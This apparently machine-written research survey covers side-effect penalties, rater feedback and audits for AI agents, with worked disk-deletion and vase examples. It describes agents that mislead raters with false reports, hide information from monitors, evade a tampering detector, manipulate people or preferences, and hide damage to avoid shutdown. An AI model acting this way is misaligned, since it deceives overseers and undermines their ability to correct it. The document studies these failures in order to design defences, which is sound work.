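A rater who judges a proposal has to imagine what will follow, and the agent can influence what she imagines. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue for the opposite approach, in which raters see the consequences before giving a rating. If U(s) is the value of outcome s to the user, the two kinds of rating are roughly:

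rating in advance = Σ over s of b(s | what the AI said) U(s)

rating in hindsight = Σ over s of P(s) U(s)

The belief b depends on the AI system's claims, so exaggeration raises the first rating. P comes from a world model, a system that predicts outcomes, and this model is not given those claims. The AI system can still affect the second rating through what the user decides to do, but it gains nothing by making a given choice sound better than it is. Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences because letting real people suffer them would be slow and sometimes unethical.

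They trained chatbots to advise shoppers. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution and no option had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while one trained on hindsight ratings admitted that none did. A larger language model supplied the ratings and the simulated outcomes for training. The researchers then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people, who learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement:

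| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. People were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide harm that later ones reveal. However, the conversations used prepared replies, and participants who bought nothing received no further information. A chatbot could exploit a similar gap during training by talking people out of purchases that might disappoint them, much as the booking assistant described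 earlier learned to discourage bookings.

Farquhar and colleagues object that judging outcomes brings back the cheating that MONA was meant to prevent. They tested this in the loan task by scoring each summary on the result of giving it to a separate, frozen decision-maker, instead of on the overseer's judgement. The agent again hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, because the decision-maker responded to the tone and made more profitable decisions.

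Whether raters should judge before or after the agent acts depends on what the agent could corrupt. If a reliable check can show whether a colleague's folder still exists, raters should see the result before they judge, since an agent can easily make a deletion sound harmless in advance. But if the agent might change a rater's values, it is safer to have her judge the proposal before the agent acts. Waiting gives the agent more time to change her values, and a thoroughly persuaded rater will approve in hindsight too. Rating in hindsight also requires someone to decide which consequences to show. A simulation that follows only the user would leave out the colleague whose files were deleted.

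### Evidence the agent did not write

The most direct protection against deception is a record that the agent can't alter. For the disk, the operating system could save a list of files and their sizes before and after each job, in a place where the agent can't write. The rater would see that 1,000 files had shrunk to zero bytes, whatever the agent's report said about duplicates. If the record is complete and she understands it, the agent gains nothing by lying about the files, even if it can predict her perfectly. It could still persuade her that losing them doesn't matter, or make it unpleasant for her to object.

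A complete record may be too long to read, so raters will want other AI models to help. A model can compare every file without getting tired, and it may not favour flattery as people do. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces trained models' flattery to preferences already in the human data, and takes this as support for feedback from written rules or other models. It also notes that developers can penalise excessive agreement directly if they can detect it reliably.

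However, Wang and colleagues warn that AI raters pass on their own blind spots, and that repeated retraining can give an evaluator and the model it judges the same blind spots. Wu, whose experiments on pressure appear above, also found that some AI raters depend heavily on the record of their earlier reasoning. When the experimenter calmly told DeepSeek-R1 that it had chosen the other response, it accepted this 1.5% of the time if its earlier reasoning was still in view, and 51.7% of the time if it had recorded only its choice. An AI rater should therefore keep a full record of its reasons, and the agent should not be able to argue with it.

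Using a detector's verdict as a training penalty gives the agent a reason to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector caught all the tampering by an agent it had not been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The loan monitor also failed, but its penalty may not have taught the model to hide nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, the model still hid it. The researchers think the model already tended to do this before training.

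### Several raters and random audits

Asking several people protects against one careless or unusually persuadable rater. Suppose a misleading report fools each rater 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, it fools a majority of five raters only 16% of the time. If they all read the same report and miss the same problem, it may still fool the majority 30% of the time. Voting makes things worse when a report fools most people. In one of the question-answering tests described earlier, human judges approved about 65% of the trained model's wrong answers. At that rate, a majority of five independent judges would approve 76% of them.

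An agent that can predict raters will target the blind spots they share, so it helps to choose raters who know different things. The colleague who owns the folder helps more than four extra people who only read the report. Similarly, Wu points out that averaging data removes random errors but not errors caused by how someone asks a question, because those all skew the data in the same direction.

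Random audits can do more, because an agent can't predict a fair draw. In the disk example, destroying the folder earns 10, and a misleading report reduces the expected penalty from 20 to 1. Suppose an auditor inspects the disk itself in a share q of jobs, and the system then applies the full penalty. Destruction now scores on average:

10 − [20q + 1 × (1 − q)] = 9 − 19q

Honest compression scores 8, so an audit rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, makes destruction the worse choice. A penalty of 200 for a harm that the auditor discovers would lower the necessary rate to about 0.5%, but it would also make any mistake by the auditor more damaging.

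An audit at this rate removes the incentive, even if most raters remain as gullible as before. But the auditor has to choose jobs after the agent has finished them, and the evidence has to survive until then. If the agent can tell that auditors look only at large jobs, it can behave well in those and destroy folders in the rest. Auditors also have to judge accurately, so audits work much better for detecting missing files than changed opinions.

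Developers should audit the learned penalty as well as the agent. Wu used the reward models with reversed labels, described earlier, to pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels reversed, the choices were no better than random, yet the scores the model gave them kept rising as the number of responses grew. Statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but required several trained models or a reference known to be clean. A small set of judgements collected away from the agent, by people with time to inspect the evidence, could serve as that reference.

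Uesato and colleagues suggest also using a tampering detector to decide whether to release a system. The agent gets no direct reward for evading a detector that developers keep out of training. If developers instead add the results of every audit to the training data, as they may be tempted to, the agent may learn to hide its tampering, and the detector could then wrongly indicate that the tampering has stopped.

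## Does a fixed penalty remove the incentive to influence people?

Raters need protection only because a learned penalty depends on what they report. A program that counts missing files gives the same count whatever anyone thinks of the agent, so misleading or frightening a rater doesn't lower the penalty. (If people's ratings also set the task reward, the agent still has a reason to influence those ratings.) But people also change the world that the penalty measures by deleting files, breaking vases and switching agents off, often in response to something an agent has done.

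Suppose the agent tells a colleague that the shared disk is nearly full, and she deletes her own folder of 1,000 files. In the inaction baseline nobody tells her, so her files still exist, and the agent loses 10 points for their deletion at λ = 0.01. The agent therefore has a reason to keep her from finding out about the disk. If the designers instead exempted files that other people delete, the agent could score 10 by talking her into deleting the folder, compared with 7 for compressing its own logs.

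### Restraining people or acting through them

Anyone designing a penalty on changes to the world faces the same choice of whether to count people's reactions to the AI. If reactions count, an AI that discovers a cure for cancer may keep it secret, because announcing it would lead doctors to cure many patients, a huge departure from the world without the AI. If they don't count, the AI can cause harm without penalty by getting people to do it.

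It is hard to find a comparison that avoids both problems. For example, an agent might move a vase within reach of a person, who then decides to break it. The plain inaction comparison measures the result against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The vase would have stayed whole, so the breakage counts against the agent, giving it a reason to stop the person.

One possible repair is to keep the person's behaviour the same in both worlds. In the comparison world the agent does nothing, but the person acts as if they had seen it move the vase. This works if the agent's actions never affect what the person can do. If the person presses a button in response to the agent, for example, they press it in both worlds and the button's effect cancels out. The repair fails for the vase because the person could reach it only after the agent had moved it. In the comparison world they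 swing but hit nothing, so the vase survives and the breakage still counts against the agent.

Researchers have therefore proposed an iterative comparison, which examines the agent's plan one step at a time. Let E(i, j) be the set of effects that follow if the person makes their first i moves, the agent makes its first j moves, and both then do nothing. Let E be the set of effects that actually occur under the full plan. One can write the effects that count against the agent at step t as:

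[E(t, t) − E(t, t − 1)] ∩ E

The minus sign removes the effects that would have occurred without the agent's latest move, and ∩ keeps only those that really happen.

At step 1, the agent moves the vase. The two simulations differ only in the vase's position, so the move counts toward the penalty. At step 2, the person breaks the vase. Both simulations now include the agent's earlier move and the person's blow, so the vase is broken in both and the breakage doesn't count.

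The final term deals with an agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it. If the simulation stopped the agent after the push, the vase would shatter, and the agent would incur a penalty for damage that never happens. This resembles the problem that Lindner and colleagues found with an agent that jumps and can't plan its landing.

Made-up numbers can illustrate what each design encourages. Moving the vase earns the agent 6, a displaced vase adds 1 to the penalty, and a broken one adds 10. Holding the person back takes time worth 2. In a second task, a vase blocks the agent's route. Having it smashed is worth 8, and talking someone into smashing it takes time worth 1.

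| What the agent does | Score if people's reactions count | Score if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves the vase and lets the person break it | −5 | 5 |
| Moves the vase and holds the person back | 3 | 3 |
| Smashes the vase in its way | −2 | −2 |
| Talks someone into smashing it | −3 | 7 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty counts people's reactions, the agent restrains the person in the first task and leaves the vase alone in the second. If the penalty ignores them, the agent lets the person decide in the first task and gets someone else to break the vase in the second. It could also threaten or force that person, and the penalty would still attribute the breakage to them. The iterative comparison is safe only if the agent can't corrupt the people around it. The comparison also assumes that the agent can identify everyone whose decisions matter and predict what they will do.

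### Whether the penalty could discourage influence

Counting people's reactions in the penalty might work better than the table suggests, because restraining someone is itself a large effect. If restraining the person added 6 to the penalty, moving the vase and restraining them would score 6 − 1 − 2 − 6 = −3, so the agent would do better to leave the vase where it was. On this view, a penalty that counts reactions could teach an agent to avoid undue influence altogether.

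It is difficult to count restraint as an effect without encouraging the agent to offset its earlier effects. If the penalty measures how far people's behaviour has moved from what it would have been without the agent, then an agent that has already influenced them gains by steering them back. For example, if an agent deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, everything people do afterwards differs from the baseline, and the agent could reduce its penalty by killing them.

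This suggests that the trade-off can also be described as one between offsetting and manipulation. For a penalty that counts reversible changes, the plain inaction baseline removes the advantage of acting through people but encourages offsetting. A stepwise comparison prevents offsetting but lets people's reactions become part of the baseline. Combining the two might avoid both problems, but the suggestion came without a worked-out design.

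The stepwise baseline with rollouts, which Krakovna and colleagues use, falls between the two if the simulation also predicts people's reactions. The agent then incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it moves the vase. It gains nothing by stopping the person afterwards, because the vase also breaks in the baseline. But it still has a reason to limit people's reactions in advance. It might choose a gentler action that provokes less of a response, which is desirable, or it might lock the door before touching the vase.

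Ruling out bad kinds of influence directly would require specifying which kinds are bad. An agent could start a forest fire itself, persuade someone to start it, make a remark that predictably provokes someone into it, or set off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. None of these fires would have happened without the agent, so a comparison with inaction treats them all alike. A person who breaks a vase at gunpoint and one who breaks it for their own reasons are both responding to something the agent did. A formula probably couldn't separate these cases without a judgement about which forms of influence are acceptable.

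### Hiding damage to avoid being switched off

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue its auxiliary goals, so it doesn't need a list of effects or a rule about who caused them. But it gives the agent a different reason to care about people's decisions. An agent that has been switched off can't pursue those goals, so anything that changes the chance of shutdown also changes the penalty.

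Suppose that causing some damage gives the agent a 50% chance of being switched off by a person who would otherwise have left it on. On average the agent loses half of its attainable value, which adds about 0.5λ to the scaled penalty. When the agent can't hide the damage, this usefully deters it from harm that people would object to, even if the auxiliary goals have nothing to do with that harm. But if it can easily hide the damage, it avoids the extra 0.5λ by doing so, which gives it a reason to deceive people even though nobody is rating it.

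This depends on the agent predicting how people will react, and concealment could itself change some attainable values. The gridworld tests of AUP included an off switch but no person the agent could mislead, so they don't show which of the two behaviours the agent would adopt.

### A message that the penalty ignores

People's reactions can make it impossible for a low-impact AI to do anything useful. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that news of an AI's actions alone might spread and affect economic policy or AI development. They suggest sealing the AI in a box, partly so that people can't see whether it is running. But the AI still has to tell someone its results, and a useful message is bound to change what people do.

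Their simplest solution is to exempt the message from the penalty. Their original formula compares the probability of each combination of listed facts, V_w, when the AI is on (X) and when it is off (¬X). The new version also takes the content of the message, O, as given on both sides:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

The second probability is defined only if the same message could also appear when the AI is off. A separate system therefore sends a random message whenever the AI is off, so any text has at least a tiny chance of appearing.

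Suppose the AI writes a message that has a 90% chance of persuading a minister to cancel a vaccination programme that would otherwise go ahead. Under the original formula, the cancellation could add nearly 0.9 to the penalty if the list includes vaccinations and few other facts. The new formula uses a different comparison, with a world where the same words appeared by chance. The minister reads them in that world too and is just as likely to cancel the programme, so the difference is zero.

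Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that exempting the message from the penalty doesn't make it safe. The exemption is meant to block the AI's other routes to influence, such as taking over more computers, and confine the danger to the text. But an AI that is good at persuasion may not need another route. If persuading people helps with its task, the penalty gives it no reason to hold back and some reason to prefer persuasion to penalized actions.

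A second version takes a successful result, rather than the message, as given. In the paper's example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random system picks one. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, people later announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares the world where the AI's advice succeeded with one where a random pick succeeded, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

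This should cover some of the persuasion that the first version ignores. If the AI's advice also talked its readers into cancelling a vaccination programme, that would count as a difference, because a lucky random pick would not have done so. The announcement only selects which worlds to compare. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that rewarding the AI for bringing about the announcement would be very dangerous, because people might make it without receiving good advice. The method also works only for results that could plausibly have happened without the AI, so it suits choosing a stock better than inventing a new medicine.

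### Penalising changes in what people want

Designers could instead treat a change in a person's preferences as a side effect and penalise it directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with systems that choose what to show users, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Such a system may learn to change what people like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

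They represent a user's preferences at step t by a list of numbers uₜ, and the item the user picks by another list xₜ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written xₜ·uₜ, gives the user's engagement with the item. The distance between the preferences that a recommender produces and some "safe" preferences is then:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe)]

Suppose a user at first gets a value of 1 from gardening videos and 0 from angry political clips, and after a few months gets 0 from gardening and 2 from the clips. If the initial preferences are the safe ones, each clip the user picks adds 2 to the distance. But the distance includes only changes in the value of items the user picks. If the recommender offered only cooking videos, which the user values as much as before, the distance would be zero even though the user had lost interest in gardening.

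The safe preferences serve as the baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use two versions. The first is the user's initial preferences, which resemble a starting-state baseline and have the same weakness. People change their minds on their own, and a recommender trained only to minimise the distance from their initial preferences would act to keep those preferences unchanged, much as the agent in the Sushi world kept the food from being eaten. The second is the set of preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with people who could see all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed, but nobody can collect data on such people.

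Subtracting λ times each of the two distances from engagement gives:

(1 − 2λ) × engagement now + λ × engagement under initial preferences + λ × engagement under random-recommender preferences

With λ = 1/3, the three terms have equal weight, as they did in the experiments. These used simulated users, who tended to adopt whatever preferences they expected to be rewarding. The researchers also made users more predictable if they held certain preferences, so that a recommender would have a reason to push them there. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs:

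| Recommender | Engagement | Under initial preferences | Under random-recommender preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term planner drove users towards a single set of preferences and eventually showed them things they would originally have slightly disliked. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced the long-term planner's engagement by about 30%, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. The penalised systems were trained on the same quantities that appear in the last two columns, so the improvement shows that the penalty works as designed. It doesn't show that users would want the remaining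 changes.

A real company can't observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how they would change under a new recommender. A long-term planner trained with this model and the penalty still did well when the researchers measured its effects on the true simulated preferences. The model overestimated the value of the version without the penalty under random-recommender preferences, at 1.48 instead of the true −1.83, but still ranked the two recommenders correctly. The method also requires designers to specify how preferences lead to choices, and real people's preferences depend on beliefs about much more than what a website will show them next.

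### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit instead of a penalty, which they call bounded influence. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at step t, π the AI system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. The system's influence at step t is the distance d between the average preferences under the two policies:

Δₜ = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

A policy is acceptable only if the sum of Δₜ over all steps is at most B and no single Δₜ exceeds δ_max. Enough task reward can outweigh a side-effect penalty, but it cannot make a policy that breaks either of these limits acceptable.

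Kanwal and Tran intend B to limit the total change and δ_max to limit its speed, but the formulas don't quite do this, because Δₜ is the whole gap from the baseline at step t, not the amount added during that step. The system could therefore open a gap of δ_max all at once, and a lasting change uses up more of B at every step. If B is 3 and a tutor shifts a student's preferences by 0.2, the budget runs out after 15 steps. To stay within the limit for longer, the tutor would have to return the student's preferences to the baseline, which is offsetting applied to a person's interests.

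Averaging can also hide influence. If a system is equally likely to move someone's political position from 0 to 1 or from 0 to −1, the average is still 0, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would avoid this. The paper offers the formulas as a starting point and reports no experiments with them.

Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of π₀ open and suggest that it should depend on the setting. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, while a human tutor might be the right comparison for an AI tutor. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if a person's existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as addiction.

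Suppose a gambler's craving is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and would rise to 0.9 without help. A system that reduces it to 0.3 has an influence of 0.6, while one that keeps it at 0.8 to protect the casino's profits has an influence of only 0.1. With δ_max = 0.2, the limit would rule out the first system and allow the second. If π₀ were instead a good addiction counsellor who would have brought the craving down to 0.3, the limit would allow the first system and rule out the second, but the designers would first have to decide that the gambler should want to gamble less.

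## Can fixed and learned penalties cover each other's failures?

Choosing an addiction counsellor as the baseline is a human judgement, and researchers disagree about how much human judgement a side-effect penalty needs. Several have proposed combining a written formula with human feedback, hoping that each will catch what the other misses. This works only if an action that gets past the formula is unlikely to get past the raters too.

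### The case for a written formula

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed both defining a penalty and learning one, without choosing between them. They thought a defined penalty would depend heavily on how designers represent the world. For example, a spinning fan could count as an unchanging object or as one that changes constantly. They expected a learned penalty to be more flexible. If designers trained it separately from the task, they could reuse it for other tasks. A penalty known to produce safe behaviour in one task might also be easier to certify for another.

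Krakovna and colleagues expected a fixed penalty built into the reward to be more robust than a rule learned from human oversight. They thought it was unclear how well oversight could teach an agent a general rule for avoiding side effects, since that would depend on how varied its training situations were and how well it generalised from them, and both are hard to measure. They suggested combining the penalty with human oversight so that people would have to supply less feedback. Their experiments did not test whether fixed penalties are more robust than learned ones, because they compared fixed penalties only with one another.

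Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation (AUP), gave another reason for keeping human values out of the penalty formula. A side-effect penalty is most useful when an AI system has failed to learn what people want, and a penalty that relies on the same kind of learning may fail at the same time.

Turner later distinguished two purposes for a penalty. One is to stop a very capable agent from gaining power, which he thinks requires little or no information about values. The other is to prevent particular harms, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He thinks a penalty can go a long way towards this without such information, but not all the way, because the choice between cats and pigeons depends on values and some harms happen too far away to affect the agent's options. He gives priority to limiting power because people can recover from most of the agent's mistakes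 if they can still correct it.

But some harms can't be undone. One critic asked whether an AI might cause extreme suffering to extort something from people, which might take very little power. Turner replied that AUP would discourage this if people were likely to respond by switching the agent off. The critic pointed out that the agent might force its victims to keep quiet.

### The case for human judgement

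A penalty on change treats harmful and harmless changes alike unless someone specifies which changes are harmful. That is why the chemical plant released poison, because the poison weighed less than oxygen. Amodei and colleagues similarly described side effects as a stand-in for harm to other people's interests. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to avoid it.

Armstrong's example is a robot that has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water standing at the edge. The fastest route knocks the bucket into the pool. How easily the same action can be undone depends on why people value the water. If they only want a bucketful, the robot can refill it afterwards. If a factory needs the exact balance of salts in that water, restoring it is difficult. If the water is from a dead husband's last bath, nothing can replace it.

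Armstrong argues that always avoiding the bucket doesn't generalise as a policy. Almost every action destroys something that somebody could conceivably value, so an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. Krakovna suggested lowering λ when the task is urgent, such as putting out a fire on the far side of the pool. That lets the robot knock over the bucket, but it also reduces the penalty for every other side effect. She suggested distinguishing bathwater from ordinary water by giving different weights to the states or goals in the formula.

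In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said it is probably impossible to build a penalty that is both useful and independent of human values. She credited the point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who has argued that it is hard for a penalty to be independent of values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI system do useful work.

A penalty may not need to contain everything people value. Armstrong notes that people with very different values can agree that a change is small. Krakovna thinks a penalty can include some human preferences, as long as it needs less information than teaching an AI system values in general. She told AXRP that she wasn't certain it would need less, but thought a separate penalty, even a partly learned one, might make the agent's reward easier to interpret.

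The small experiments by Shah and colleagues described earlier suggest that each approach can cover some of the other's failures. Their learned reward led the robot to supply a battery that Alice wanted, while the fixed penalties protected a vase that the learned reward did not protect.

### Adding both penalties to the disk example

The simplest combination subtracts both penalties from the task reward. In the disk example, the fixed penalty is 0.01 for each missing file, and the learned penalty is 20 times the chance that a rater objects. The last column replaces the agent's report with an independent record of every changed file, and assumes that the rater recognises the harm:

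| Action | Task reward | Fixed penalty | Learned penalty, from report | Score with both | Score with both, from record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compress own logs | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Delete the folder, report accurately | 10 | 10 | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Delete the folder, report misleadingly | 10 | 10 | 1 | −1 | −20 |
| Empty the files, report accurately | 10 | 0 | 20 | −10 | −10 |
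| Empty the files, report misleadingly | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 | −10 |

Adding the two penalties together helps. Deleting the folder and lying about it scored 9 under the learned penalty alone, and emptying the files and admitting it scored 10 under the fixed penalty alone. Both now score below zero. But emptying the files and lying about it still scores 10 − 0 − 1 = 9, which is higher than the 8 − 1 − 0 = 7 for compression. Emptying files doesn't change the file count, and the false report hides the damage, so the agent gets past both penalties.

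Fixed and learned penalties can miss the same harmful shortcut even if their failures are unrelated. Suppose an agent has 100 harmful shortcuts to choose from. The fixed formula misses 20 of them, and misleading reports can hide 10 from the raters who train the learned penalty. If the two groups are unrelated, about two shortcuts will get past both penalties on average, and there is a 90% chance that at least one will. A capable agent that searches for the highest score needs to find only one of these, whereas an agent that chose shortcuts at random would rarely pick one.

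With the independent record, every destructive action scores −10 or lower. In this example, that better evidence is enough without the file count, since the learned penalty alone would then give 8 for compression and −10 for any destruction. Adding the file count lowers the score for compression.

The count becomes useful again if the agent can influence the rater in other ways. Suppose she sees the record but is afraid to object, so the learned penalty is zero. Deleting the files then scores 0, because the count still penalizes it, but emptying them scores 10. The designers could reduce that score to 0 by counting emptied files as well as missing ones. Raters who discover a new kind of damage can therefore help designers extend the formula, which will then apply even if a later rater stays silent.

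### Learning the weights

Adding a formula and a learned penalty also adds their mistakes. If the colleague actually wants her old folder deleted, an accurately informed rater has no objection, but the agent still loses 10 points for the missing files. Krakovna and colleagues' suggestion of learned weights could avoid this. Their general formula for a deviation is:

deviation = Σₓ wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(actual))

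Here x is a state or a goal, Vₓ measures how well the agent could reach it, and f determines whether increases count as well as decreases. In ordinary relative reachability, every state has the same weight. In the learned version, people would rate or compare outcomes, a learning system would find the weights wₓ that best explain their judgements, and the weighted formula would set the agent's penalty.

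In the disk example, designers might write a formula that counts the colleague's files and the agent's logs separately and includes emptied files in the counts. Accurate feedback could then set the weight at 0.02 for each of the colleague's files and 0 for each log. With those weights, emptying her folder would add 20 to the penalty and score −10, while compression would score 8.

However, the penalty can still be too small if the learned weight is wrong, even when the fixed formula counts every file correctly. If raters had seen only misleading reports during training, the system might have learned a weight of 0.001 for the colleague's files. The penalty for destroying all 1,000 would then be 1, and the score would be 9.

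### Asking before acting

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high fixed penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback, instead of subtracting it from the reward. They think this could help when the task reward and the penalty conflict. They don't specify a procedure, but one for the disk might work like this:

1. The agent predicts how many files its plan would remove.
2. If the number is below 500, it goes ahead.
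3. If the number is 500 or more, it describes the plan to a rater and asks for permission.
4. If she agrees, it acts without a penalty. If she refuses, it compresses its logs instead.

This works well if the colleague wants the folder deleted, since the agent scores 10 after one question. But it protects less against a misleading agent than adding the penalties does. If a false description gets permission 95% of the time, planning to delete the folder has an expected score of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9, compared with −1 when both penalties apply. The agent can also empty the files without asking, because that doesn't remove any of them.

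Zhang and colleagues' robot follows a stricter procedure. It starts with a list of permitted changes and must ask about any others. Krakovna and colleagues note that this procedure depends on describing the world as a set of features. If the description records only whether the folder exists, the robot can empty the files without changing any feature, so it doesn't ask.

Such a list also has to account for the setting. Putting a vase on a conveyor belt may be a normal step in a vase factory, but it destroys the vase if the belt ends in a drop. A short list will block useful solutions that its designers didn't foresee, unless people are willing to answer many questions.

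The ways of combining the penalties differ in which mistakes they allow:

| Combination | A harmful change gets through if | A welcome change is penalised or blocked if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add both penalties | Both miss it | Either counts it by mistake |
| Learn the formula's weights | The formula misses it or its weight is too low | The formula registers it and its weight is too high |
| Ask when the fixed penalty is high | The formula misses it or the rater wrongly agrees | The formula registers it and the rater wrongly refuses |
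| Ask about anything not permitted | The list wrongly permits it, the state description omits it or the rater wrongly agrees | The list omits it and the rater wrongly refuses |

Adding the penalties is the only method that requires both to fail before harm gets through. Weights and questions are useful mainly for preventing unnecessary penalties and saving people's time, but with either method an agent needs to defeat only the formula or the rater, whichever is easier.

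### Repairing a hand-written reward

Another approach is to write a complete reward function and use feedback to correct its mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn a correction g for each transition from a state s to a state s′ through an action a:

corrected reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

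The correction starts at zero. In each round, the system trains an agent on the current reward, collects complete runs of its behaviour, and pairs them with runs by a reference agent, which might follow simple rules or imitate people. Raters choose the run they prefer in each pair, and a neural network learns a new correction from all the comparisons so far.

The method keeps the correction close to zero for both runs when the raters agree with the written reward about which is better. When they disagree, it keeps the correction close to zero only for the run the raters prefer, so the system mainly lowers the reward for the run they reject. This works well when the written reward gives too high a score to some harmful action. Both restrictions weaken over successive rounds, in case the written reward is wrong in some other way.

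The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks with flawed rewards:

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Behaviour it encouraged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict restrictions even when infections were low |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Put the cost of treatment first | Saving money at the expense of the patient's health |
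| Controlling driverless cars near a motorway | Measured average speed instead of commuting time | Blocking the slip road so that other cars couldn't join |
| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | Counted tomatoes that only looked watered | Visiting a sprinkler square and leaving some tomatoes dry |

Within the number of comparisons allowed, the repaired reward matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, in all four tasks. After two rounds, it was well ahead in every task except traffic, where it matched learning from scratch. The trained agents also did better than the reference agents. These results are encouraging for combining the two sources, although each is an average of only three training runs. The method also needed a lot of feedback, from 361 comparisons per round in the traffic and tomato tasks to 6,241 in the pandemic task.

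Some of the alternatives combined a reward with a fixed penalty on unfamiliar behaviour:

score = reward − λ × difference from the reference agent's behaviour

Developers often use a penalty of this kind when training language models on human feedback. It compares the agent with a reference agent rather than comparing the world with a baseline. If the reference agent is poor, a high λ keeps the new agent poor as well, and a low λ lets it exploit mistakes in the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the reference agent only for comparison, so the new agent can behave very differently from it. Their method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference agent behaved randomly.

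A repaired reward can still have gaps. In the insulin task, the agent's performance eventually fell when the researchers trained it on the final reward for much longer than they had during the repairs. They also prove that once another round no longer changes the agent's behaviour, the agent does at least as well as the reference agent. But the proof assumes that raters always judge correctly and compare every possible pair of runs by the two agents.

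The experiments used a program instead of human raters. It produced preferences from the true reward, with some random errors, so the agent had no one to deceive or pressure. This matters most in the tomato task, where the written reward counts tomatoes that only look watered. The program had access to which tomatoes were wet, but a person looking at the same scene might also have counted the ones that only looked watered.

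In the disk example, if the written reward is the task reward minus the file count, it gives 10 for emptying the files and 7 for compression. Raters who see an accurate record prefer compression, so the correction has to lower the reward for emptying by more than 3. Raters who believe a misleading report may prefer emptying, because it seems to free more space with no downside. Their preference then agrees with the written reward, which the method treats as a reason to leave the reward unchanged.
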